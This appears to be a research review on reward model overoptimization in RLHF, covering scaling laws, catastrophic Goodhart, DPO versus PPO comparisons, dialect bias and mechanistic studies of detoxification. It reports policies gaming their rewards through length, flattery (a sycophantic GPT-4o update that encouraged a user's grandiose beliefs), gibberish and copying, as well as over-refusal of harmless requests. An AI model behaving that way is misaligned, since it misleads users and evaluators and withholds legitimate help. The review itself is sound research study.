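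The reward model's preference also differed from the human choice on 26% of the pairs, even though it had been trained on this dataset. On 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had matched the human choice and the later one didn't. Much of this disagreement may be noise in the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses as equal in helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. That might mean the annotators erred, or that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model make the same mistakes about what people wanted.

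### The overoptimization curve

Because a preference-trained reward model is imperfect, training against it for long enough can make the policy worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and had it choose the better response in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices. They then optimized a policy against a smaller model's score, called the proxy reward, and checked the results with the gold reward.

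They found that the gold reward depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With R as the gain in gold reward, the formulas are

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α measures how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how quickly errors in the proxy reduce the gain.

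In reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d, equals zero, so d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, then d is exp(1.5), or 4.48, and the KL divergence is 20 nats. The gold reward at the peak is β times d, or 0.90 standard deviations above its starting level. It falls to 0.70 at 60 nats and returns to its starting level at 148 nats, while the proxy reward keeps rising throughout. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β).

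One of the paper's examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten candidate answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge", the correct answer. Among a hundred, it scored a description of a tornado highest, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold reward from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, it scored an answer about a pothole highest, and that answer's gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the correct answer's.

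Gao and colleagues distinguish two effects. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, some texts score high only because of the noise. With normally distributed noise that varies as much as the gold reward does, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. Such noise slows the rise in gold reward but can't make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training pairs but stop being better beyond a certain length.

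Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before the gold reward fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can be wrong for the other.

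Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. But their experiments don't measure the gap between the gold reward and what people want, and they don't show that a classifier trained on reviews or comments would follow the same curve.

If developers collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the proxy, the formula predicts a further gain of βd log k, where k is the number of rounds. In the example above, a second round would add 0.62 to the gold reward at d = 4.48. This assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. A classifier trained once on old comments is not corrected with new data from the policy.

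### Direct methods and the amount of data

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. The three methods differ in how they penalize the gap between preferred and rejected summaries. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

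The win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. With a weak KL constraint, most runs performed best after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves well, with the win rate in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results are stronger evidence for the curve's general shape than for the formula's logarithm. The model's accuracy at predicting which response people preferred was only weakly related to the quality of its own summaries so, as with classifiers, good test accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy.

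Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examine how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

s √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The expected best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so even perfect use of the comparisons can't do much better than that.

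With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the second limit is 8.7 nats, and a KL budget above that allows no further gain. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise the maximum gain by only about a third.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold reward grew as a constant plus a multiple of the square root of log M. With noiseless labels, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M instead of its square root fit almost as well. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so their results don't cover the difficulties of training a policy by reinforcement learning.

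The factor p suggests one possible advantage of narrow classifiers. A label marking an insult as toxic is informative for many prompts, whereas a judgement about the best answer to a medical question may be of little use for scoring a poem. If so, a given number of labels should support more optimization of a narrow attribute than of overall quality. Aouad and colleagues didn't test this, and the extra optimization wouldn't help if the narrow attribute were a poor stand-in for what users want.

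### Rare texts with enormous scores

An unbounded reward creates another danger, which depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is a text's true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential function as the threshold rises.

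Suppose that the reference model's texts have an error above t with probability 1/t³, so that one text in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that wrote such texts one time in a thousand and otherwise copied the reference model would raise its average reward by more than 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. By using even rarer texts with larger errors, it could gain any amount of reward with almost no divergence. Its true value would hardly change, because it would still copy the reference model nearly all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

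The KL penalty works better if errors are light-tailed. If the probability of an error above t is exp(−t), the policy that uses errors above 1,000 has a KL divergence of about 1 nat for the same gain of about 1, and choosing even rarer texts doesn't reduce the divergence needed for that gain. The formula for the optimal policy divides by the average of exp(r/β), which is infinite for every β under a heavy-tailed reward, so no optimal policy exists in that case.

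Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. The evidence from random strings was less clear for one of the reward models. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best string one time in a hundred would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. A more powerful search might find strings with higher rewards, but the evidence so far doesn't point to heavy tails.

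Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty makes the policy's true value rise without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues instead observed true value decline. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors depend on quality. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad texts exactly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores would then go mostly to mediocre texts that the model overrates, even though its errors average zero at every level of quality.

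A classifier's probability p can't be heavy-tailed, because it never exceeds 1. Texts that a policy writes one time in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to its average p. To gain much reward, the policy has to change a substantial share of its texts. By Pinsker's inequality, raising the average p by 0.4 requires a KL divergence of at least 2 × 0.4², or 0.32 nats. Developers lose this protection if they use the log-odds as the reward.

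The limit prevents only exploits that depend on rare, enormous scores. In the Sudoku experiments by Pang and colleagues, the average p exceeded 0.8 even though most grids were invalid. Limiting a reward can also remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would have no reason to avoid huge losses if its developers cut off the reward below a certain level.

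### Length, flattery and caution

Policies trained on preferences often exploit the reward model through broad habits of style. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, lists answers that are long and sound confident but are no more helpful, and repetition of rare tokens that happen to score well. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, add redundancy and excessive caution. The repetition of rare tokens resembles the gibberish that Ziegler's policy wrote for a sentiment classifier, but the other habits differ from typical classifier exploits.

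Classifier rewards tend to shorten a policy's texts, while preference-trained reward models often lengthen them, as in the summaries that Roit and colleagues compared. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models and those with a tighter KL limit relied more on length. A length penalty changed the relationship between divergence and quality but didn't stop overoptimization.

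Lambert's example of flattery is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged the idea. Lambert explains that preference data can reinforce such behaviour by giving support and confidence more weight than accuracy.

The evidence on hedging is mixed. Lambert's list includes a confident tone, and other researchers have found that reward models tend to score expressions of uncertainty lower. But Miao and colleagues list overly cautious answers among the results of training too long against a reward model. Which habit a policy learns probably depends on whether the annotators mainly judged helpfulness or safety.

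Both kinds of reward can lead to needless refusals. Early chat models from Meta and Anthropic refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, which means to stop a program. Toxicity classifiers make a similar mistake when they rely on particular words. Lambert attributes such refusals to the developers' choice of data and instructions as well as to RLHF, and reports that they have become less common.

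These differences affect how developers should check a policy. Readers can easily spot gibberish or refusals of harmless requests. Flattery and unnecessary length are harder to catch, because the people rating the final policy may like them for the same reasons as the people whose choices trained the reward model. Raters therefore need to check facts and compare answers of similar length, not just pick the answer they prefer.

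### African American English

Reward models trained on preferences can share toxicity classifiers' bias against African American English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They used rules to translate the prompts and responses into African American English, then checked whether each model still scored the better response higher.

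Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In the original version, a reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN, but after translation it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

In a test closer to what a policy would learn, Mire and colleagues kept the prompt in African American English and compared the scores of the same response in that dialect and in white-aligned English. All 17 reward models favoured the white-aligned response, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training on these scores would reward a policy for answering in white-aligned English whatever dialect the user wrote in. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect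 as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

Part of the penalty may be a reaction to awkward translations. Speakers of the dialect judged that the translation rules preserved meaning well, but rated the results only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six reward models significantly favoured white-aligned English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no clear preference. But most of these texts were tweets, and Mire and colleagues had to score them without a prompt, which is not how developers use reward models.

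Results for newer models are less consistent. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models reasoning problems written in both dialects, with the same correct answer following both versions of each problem. Eight models had a significant preference overall, but the effects were at most 0.25 standard deviations, and the favoured dialect changed with the type of problem. This test varied only the prompt. Scores for different prompts aren't necessarily comparable, and GRPO ignores differences between them anyway. The results are therefore weaker evidence of what a policy would learn than Mire and colleagues' comparison of responses.

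Yang also had the models score single words as answers to a question about "the greatest thing ever". Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than words found only in the standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". So testing a list of suspect words, which exposes many of a toxicity classifier's biases, could miss a dialect penalty that a reward model applies to whole responses.

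## Whether results from classifier rewards hold for preference-trained reward models

Many findings about reward training come from experiments that used a sentiment or toxicity classifier in place of human judges. Some follow from mathematics that applies to any reward, such as the formula for the optimal policy, so they also hold for preference-trained reward models. Others may depend on the experiments' short texts, consistent labels or small models, and researchers have checked only some of these findings with human preferences.

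### What a classifier gives an experimenter

When a policy trained on human preferences performs badly, it is hard to tell whether the reward model failed to capture what people wanted or the training algorithm failed to raise the reward. A classifier lets an experimenter test these possibilities separately. The experimenter first trains directly on the classifier's score to see how well the algorithm works, then switches to a reward model learned from the classifier's choices and measures how much performance drops.

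Because the reward was known, Ziegler and colleagues could also estimate the optimal policy's reward. The estimate requires scoring far more continuations of each prompt than labellers could. At high divergences it is impractical even with a classifier. At 20 nats, for example, it would take on the order of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, continuations per prompt.

Ziegler and colleagues ran their simulation with five random seeds, but found it expensive to repeat runs with human labels. They warn that, as a result, one of the differences they found between summarization policies may be largely noise.

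A classifier always gives the same text the same score, so it doesn't reproduce the inconsistency of human judgement. In the sentiment task, labellers picked the best of four continuations, and two labellers made the same choice only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two of the paper's authors agreed 62% of the time. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted during training as labellers got used to the policy's new texts.

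Some of the simulations described earlier add random noise to a classifier's choices, but random noise doesn't reproduce the shortcuts people take when careful judgement would be slow. A policy can learn to exploit those shortcuts.

### A review classifier in place of people

Ziegler and colleagues tested the same training method with a simulated labeller and with real ones. The simulated labeller always chose the continuation that the Amazon-review classifier scored highest. They trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the smallest GPT-2 against it, with a KL target of 8 nats. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy's classifier score was nearly as high as when PPO used the classifier directly. Early in training, the policy sometimes improved faster with the learned reward than with the classifier.

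The experiment with people used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers read excerpts from books and chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. After 5,000 choices, people preferred the trained policy's continuations to the original model's for 88% of excerpts. As in the simulation, the policy learned from choices alone, even though the real choices were much noisier.

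The simulation poorly predicted how many human labels were needed. With people, 5,000 choices worked about as well as 20,000, and the two policies split their comparisons 48% to 52%. The simulation measured how closely the policy approached the result of direct optimization, while the human experiment measured which of two policies' texts people preferred, so the difference doesn't show that noisy labels are more informative than consistent ones. People may not notice the last improvements in a sentiment score, and the larger model may also have learned the task from fewer examples.

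The classifier was an even worse guide to what people considered happy. In the comparison of 1,024 excerpts described earlier, labellers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human choices to the one trained on the review classifier 77% of the time.

Several differences could explain this result. The classifier was trained on product reviews, while the policies were continuing fiction. When judging the property, the labellers also had to consider the moods of the characters and narrator and the mood implied by events, and to reject explicit or offensive text. The review labels reflected none of these rules. A classifier trained on fiction labelled under the same instructions might have done much better.

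In a fairer test of narrow classifiers, the same labellers would mark single continuations of the same books as happy or not happy. Experimenters could train a classifier on those labels and compare the resulting policy with one trained on choices between continuations. If the two did equally well, the 77% would mainly reflect the mismatch between the original classifier's training text and the books. That mismatch still matters in practice, because developers often use classifiers that someone else built for another purpose.

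### Fresh labels and labellers' shortcuts

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether new labels help a reward model keep up with a changing policy. They compared policies trained with a reward model that learned only from labels on the original model's texts with policies whose reward model they kept retraining on new labels.

For sentiment, the policy with fresh labels and the policy with only labels collected in advance each won 50% of comparisons. For a similar task that rewarded vivid description, the policy with fresh labels won 52% to 48%. Fresh labels made a larger difference in summarization. With 60,000 labels, the policy with fresh labels won 64% to 36% on Reddit posts, though the paper's introduction gives 71%, so the exact figure is uncertain. On news articles, it won 65% to 35%. The first two tasks alone would therefore have misled developers into thinking they could collect all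 the labels in advance without losing quality.

People supplied the labels in all these experiments, so the difference can't come from using a classifier instead of people. A more likely cause is that sentiment is a narrower property than the quality of a summary. Ziegler and colleagues point out that language models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples, so a reward model may learn little more from the policy's later texts. A good summary has to be accurate, relevant and free of repetition, so more kinds of new mistakes are possible. Most available classifiers measure narrow properties, so simulations that use them may underestimate the value of fresh labels even if the simulated choices are realistic.

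The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. On Reddit, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which suggests that results varied considerably between runs.

The summarization policies also exploited the way labellers judged summaries. The Reddit policy copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time and the news policy 98% of the time. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Copying did make the summaries accurate, with 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries containing only supported statements. But Ziegler and colleagues doubted that the labellers were judging quality as intended. Labellers could work faster by relying on whether a summary copied its source, which is quick to check.

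In this case, the reward model may have predicted the labellers' choices correctly, and the choices themselves may have been the problem. An experiment that treats a classifier as the gold reward can't reveal this problem, because its simulated judge is right by definition.

### DPO and PPO on film reviews

The film review test in which DPO outperformed PPO, described earlier, also used a classifier as the gold reward. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on openings of two to eight tokens, using KL targets of 3 to 12 nats for PPO and values of β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. DPO outperformed PPO even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score.

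The comparison with direct access is better evidence about PPO's training than about its objective. If PPO had found the best policy the model could represent, no other way of training that model could have scored higher at the same divergence, so PPO must have stopped short of its optimum, as it had in Ziegler's experiments. Rafailov and colleagues tried two implementations of PPO and tuned one of them further, but better settings might have narrowed the gap.

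The DPO researchers then tested the method on human preferences. With each method at its best sampling temperature, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. When the same policies summarized news articles, which neither had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

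The dialogue experiment was a weaker test of PPO. Rafailov and colleagues used a PPO model that someone else had trained, and couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned base model. They used the best of 128 responses, chosen by a learned reward function, as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well. These results were good evidence that DPO works on human preferences, and suggested that its advantage over PPO would hold for preference-trained reward models.

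### Later comparisons on chat, safety and code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found the opposite ranking. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's dialogue pairs. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

The gap was much larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people judged helpfulness and safety separately. Starting from a model trained on general instructions, PPO made 99.5% of responses safe, while DPO reached only 55.4%. Training the model on safe responses from the dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made responses less helpful. Xu and colleagues also tried an iterative version of DPO, in which the current model generates new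 responses and a reward model ranks them. It reached 99.9%, but its responses were still much less helpful than PPO's.

They explain DPO's difficulties with an example. Suppose the reference model gives two answers, A and B, with a probability of 0.5 each, and never gives a third answer, C. The training data contains one comparison, in which A beats B. DPO's loss for this pair is

loss = log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

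where a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B. The loss is zero whenever b is zero and a is not. A policy that gives A with a probability of 0.1 and C with a probability of 0.9 is therefore perfect by this measure, although nobody has judged C. PPO can't produce that policy, because the KL penalty for writing C would be infinite.

Real models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but the example illustrates how DPO can shift probability to responses that the comparisons don't cover. In a simulation with eight possible responses, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one that the comparisons didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23.

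The film-review experiment avoided most of this difficulty. Its pairs came from the model that Rafailov and colleagues then trained, and the classifier labelled them all consistently. In the SafeRLHF experiment, the responses came from other models, and some pairs contained two unsafe answers. The film-review experiment therefore tested DPO under favourable conditions that many human preference datasets don't provide.

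Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods more broadly. They used both to train Tülu 2, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, on each of five preference datasets. PPO's average across 11 benchmarks was higher for every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. On average, PPO scored higher in coding by 2.9 points, in safety by 2.3, and in reasoning by 1.3, while DPO scored higher in truthfulness by 2.5.

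The dataset mattered far more than the algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained the model with DPO on each of 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The film-review experiment couldn't measure the effect of label quality, because all its labels came from the classifier that also scored the results.

The table puts the main comparisons together. The safety row gives DPO's result after the extra training and data cleaning.

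| Task | Source of the feedback | Measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | People | Preferred to a human-written summary | 61% | 57% |
| Dialogue | People | Preferred in a direct comparison | 30% | 42% |
| Safety | People | Safe responses | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Mixed benchmarks | People, websites and models | Average score | 57.7 | 58.4 |
| Programming contests | Test cases | Problems solved | 0.0% | 22.4% |

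The gap between PPO and DPO was widest in programming, but that experiment used no preference-trained reward model. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama and checked its programs against test cases. PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. It raised the share of contest problems solved, with up to ten submissions each, from 15.2% to 22.4%. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and the resulting model wrote a lot of meaningless code. An iterative version of DPO, which used the model's own programs, solved only 3.2%.

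The experimenters had a nearly perfect reward here, as they did with film reviews, but the ranking of the methods was reversed. Differences in task difficulty and in the source of the training texts can therefore reverse the ranking, even without a switch from a known reward to a learned one.

PPO's settings also mattered much more for code than for dialogue. The model solved 38.6% of a set of introductory programming problems before training, but only 18.0% after PPO with a small batch size. Normalizing the advantages, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model raised the share solved to 44.4%. The same changes raised the reward on dialogue only from 0.706 to 0.718. A developer who had tuned PPO on dialogue might have missed how poor the original settings were for harder tasks.

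### What theory predicts about the two methods

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out when each method should win. They use RLHF to mean training a separate reward model and then a policy. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, the outcome depends on what the models can represent:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
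|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF passes the reward model's errors on to the policy. DPO avoids this by training the policy directly on the comparisons. When only the policy is too limited, RLHF can learn the exact reward and find the best policy available, while DPO may find a worse one because it fits the comparisons rather than maximizing the reward.

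When PPO has direct access to a classifier, there is no reward model to introduce errors, so under this theory DPO cannot outperform it. This supports the conclusion that DPO did better on film reviews because PPO's optimization was incomplete.

A reward model can also be more accurate than DPO when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a text has d features and the true reward depends on only k of them. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a suitable reward model's error scales as k log(d)/n, up to smaller factors. If d is 1,000 and k is 10, these expressions are 1,000/n and 69/n, so the reward model needs about a fourteenth as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants.

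Sentiment probably depends on fewer features than overall quality does. If a separate reward model helps most when few features matter, its advantage should be greatest on narrow tasks like film reviews. But in the experiments, DPO was ahead on film reviews and PPO on most of the broader tasks, so the number of relevant features can't be the main reason the ranking changed.

### New methods on the same test bed

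Researchers have continued to use film reviews to compare DPO with its successors. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses GPT-2 Large and SiEBERT, and reports that two variants of its method earn more reward than DPO at low KL divergence. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) tests several new loss functions on the same task, and one, LRML, earns more reward than DPO when β is small. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* compares methods at 14 values of β and samples with two random seeds for each.

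Experiments with classifier rewards can show that a method optimizes a known reward more efficiently than DPO, but not that it will produce a better chat model, since DPO itself beat PPO on film reviews but not in most later comparisons. A harder test is whether the new method also works with badly matched responses and inconsistent human choices.

### Accurate reward models and good policies

The finding that a classifier can be very accurate on a test set and still be a poor reward has held up better for preference-trained reward models. Ivison and colleagues found something similar when they trained two reward models with 13 billion parameters each, one on a single dataset and the other on a mixture of datasets. The mixture raised the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average benchmark score of the policy trained with PPO fell slightly,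 from 62.2 to 61.6.

The more accurate reward model was better for choosing among several responses from the original model, with best-of-n sampling averaging 58.3, compared with 56.9 for the other reward model. This fits the pattern with classifiers, whose test accuracy is most informative when the texts stay close to the reference model's. However, PPO's slightly lower result may not be due to exploits, because the benchmark prompts differed from the reward model's training prompts.

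A larger, 70-billion-parameter reward model helped mainly in mathematics. It raised accuracy on a set of school-level problems from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

Ivison and colleagues also found some support for judging aspects of a response separately. One of their datasets contains both an overall rating and ratings of individual aspects for each response. Training with DPO on the average of the aspect ratings gave a benchmark score of 61.0, compared with 60.3 for the overall ratings. The difference is small, but it suggests that narrow judgements can be useful parts of a broader reward.

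### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models often use toxicity or sentiment because both are easy to measure. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic by looking at the model's neurons. Each neuron responds to a certain pattern in the model's internal state. When active, it adds a fixed vector to that state, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

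To find the neurons that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from another model's activations. It was trained on 561,808 online comments and separated toxic from non-toxic ones with 94% accuracy. The researchers then looked for neurons whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe's. Several of these neurons promoted swear words or insults.

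The researchers used the same probe to help produce the training data. For each of 24,576 sentences from Wikipedia, they paired GPT-2's ordinary continuation, labeled as preferred, with a toxic one produced by steering GPT-2 with PPLM and the probe. No person compared the two continuations. After DPO training on about 6,000 of these pairs, GPT-2's average Perspective toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

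The toxic neurons' vectors had hardly changed, but small changes elsewhere in the model had shifted its internal state so that these neurons were less active. When Lee and colleagues made seven of them respond ten times as strongly, the toxicity score returned to 0.458. They think this helps explain why people can undo safety training so easily.

Anand and Getzen (2024), in *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, found a similar pattern with PPO and a sentiment classifier. Training raised GPT-2's average sentiment score from 0.27 to 0.80, but almost all the weights they examined kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values (1 means two vectors point in the same direction). Amplifying the neurons most associated with negative words lowered the score to 0.43, undoing about 70% of the gain.

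Unlike Lee and colleagues, they found that some of these neurons became more active after training. They also tried adding a reward for changing the negative neurons' weights, but couldn't find a setting that removed the negative associations without damaging the model's language.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues repeated Lee's experiment on GPT-2 and three larger models, using the same 24,576 pairs. They took each model from before training and set its toxic neurons to their post-training activity levels. If reduced activity in these neurons were the main cause of the improvement, this change alone should have produced most of it.

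| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | With only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |

Most of the effect came from small changes spread across many other neurons. Some of these neurons promoted toxic words only slightly, and others suppressed them. When Yang and colleagues changed all the neurons that had moved the model away from toxicity, toxicity fell more than it had with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models.

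This means the original explanation was incomplete for GPT-2 and accounted for almost none of the reduction in toxicity in two of the larger models. The training pairs were the same, so the problem appeared without a change of reward. Lee's success in restoring toxicity is still consistent with this, because amplifying a few toxic neurons can make a model offensive even if suppressing them contributed only a little to reducing its toxicity.

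All three studies used classifiers as rewards, and none repeated the experiment with a reward model trained on human preferences. The finding that weights change very little may well hold for such models too. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the KL constraint, and Anand and Getzen to the limit that PPO places on each update. Both restrictions also apply with a preference-trained reward model. Longer training on more varied data could still change the weights more.

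The search for particular neurons seems less likely to transfer, because helpfulness has no recognizable vocabulary as toxicity does. A neuron that promotes swear words is easy to identify, but even for toxicity, the easily identified neurons explained only a small part of the change.

### Recovering the reward from a trained model

In other experiments, researchers try to work out what reward a trained model learned. Marks and colleagues used the VADER dictionary reward because they knew the exact rating of every word. They trained three models with 70 to 160 million parameters and used probes to estimate the ratings from the models' activations.

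The estimates ranked the words poorly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.02 and 0.09. Only the highest value was statistically distinguishable from zero. For one model, the probe's rating for "precious" was −0.81, while VADER's is 2.7.

The probes did better at telling positive words from negative ones, correctly classifying 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rankings if both describe the same words, because with that many signs correct, tau should be around 0.35 even if the order within each group were random. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models had failed to learn the exact ratings or the probes had failed to find them. Marks and colleagues found larger errors for words that the models rarely wrote, which suggests that the models had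 learned those ratings less well.

The researchers came close to repeating the experiment with human preferences. They used DPO to train the same three models and a version of Gemma on Anthropic's dialogue pairs, then trained new probes to distinguish good responses from bad ones. The probes were at least 99.9% accurate, but this task was far easier than estimating the rating of each word, and the earlier experiment had used PPO. The models may already have distinguished harmful from harmless text before fine-tuning. Probing the original models in the same way would show how much the preference training added.

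In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a toxicity reward using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. They used PPO and a toxicity classifier to train two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They then fitted a new reward function that scored non-toxic examples above toxic ones. This function classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

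These figures were slightly better than the original classifier's, which is a mixed result because a perfect copy of the original reward would have reproduced its mistakes. The researchers had sorted the examples by toxicity, so the new function could learn to recognize toxicity without learning the original reward's peculiarities, which would matter most to a developer looking for an unknown exploit.

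Joselowitz and colleagues also found that quite different rewards fitted the examples about equally well. Of 60 versions saved during training, eight had an F1 above 0.80, but some of these mainly penalized toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. This ambiguity would remain with human preferences, and might be worse because people's choices reflect many attributes at once.

Training new policies on the recovered rewards reduced the smaller model's probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, the probability fell only from 23.7% to 22.3%, but the original reward reduced it only to 22.2%. The larger model is therefore only a weak test of whether the recovered reward can replace the original.

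Neither study includes a comparable test of these methods on a preference-trained reward model. As described earlier, IR³'s reconstructed scores closely matched those of five reward models. That match is better evidence than high accuracy on a toxicity task that developers can recover part of a complex reward.

### The case for classifier test beds

Classifier experiments are still useful as a first test. An algorithm that can't optimize a known sentiment score is unlikely to do better with noisy human choices, and the experimenter can find this out without paying for labels. Ziegler and colleagues found that errors were hard to trace when they collected human labels and trained the policy at the same time. They often had to switch off part of the system to find the cause.

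Shared artificial data can also help researchers correct one another. Yang and colleagues could test Lee's explanation on four models because they had the same pairs and could measure toxicity automatically. Their disagreement would have been harder to interpret if the two studies had used different groups of human labellers.

Failures on a test bed can also reveal problems that occur elsewhere. Pang and colleagues' Sudoku and translation experiments showed how a reward can make a policy overuse a harmless feature. ChatGPT's goblins were a later, similar case in a widely used product.

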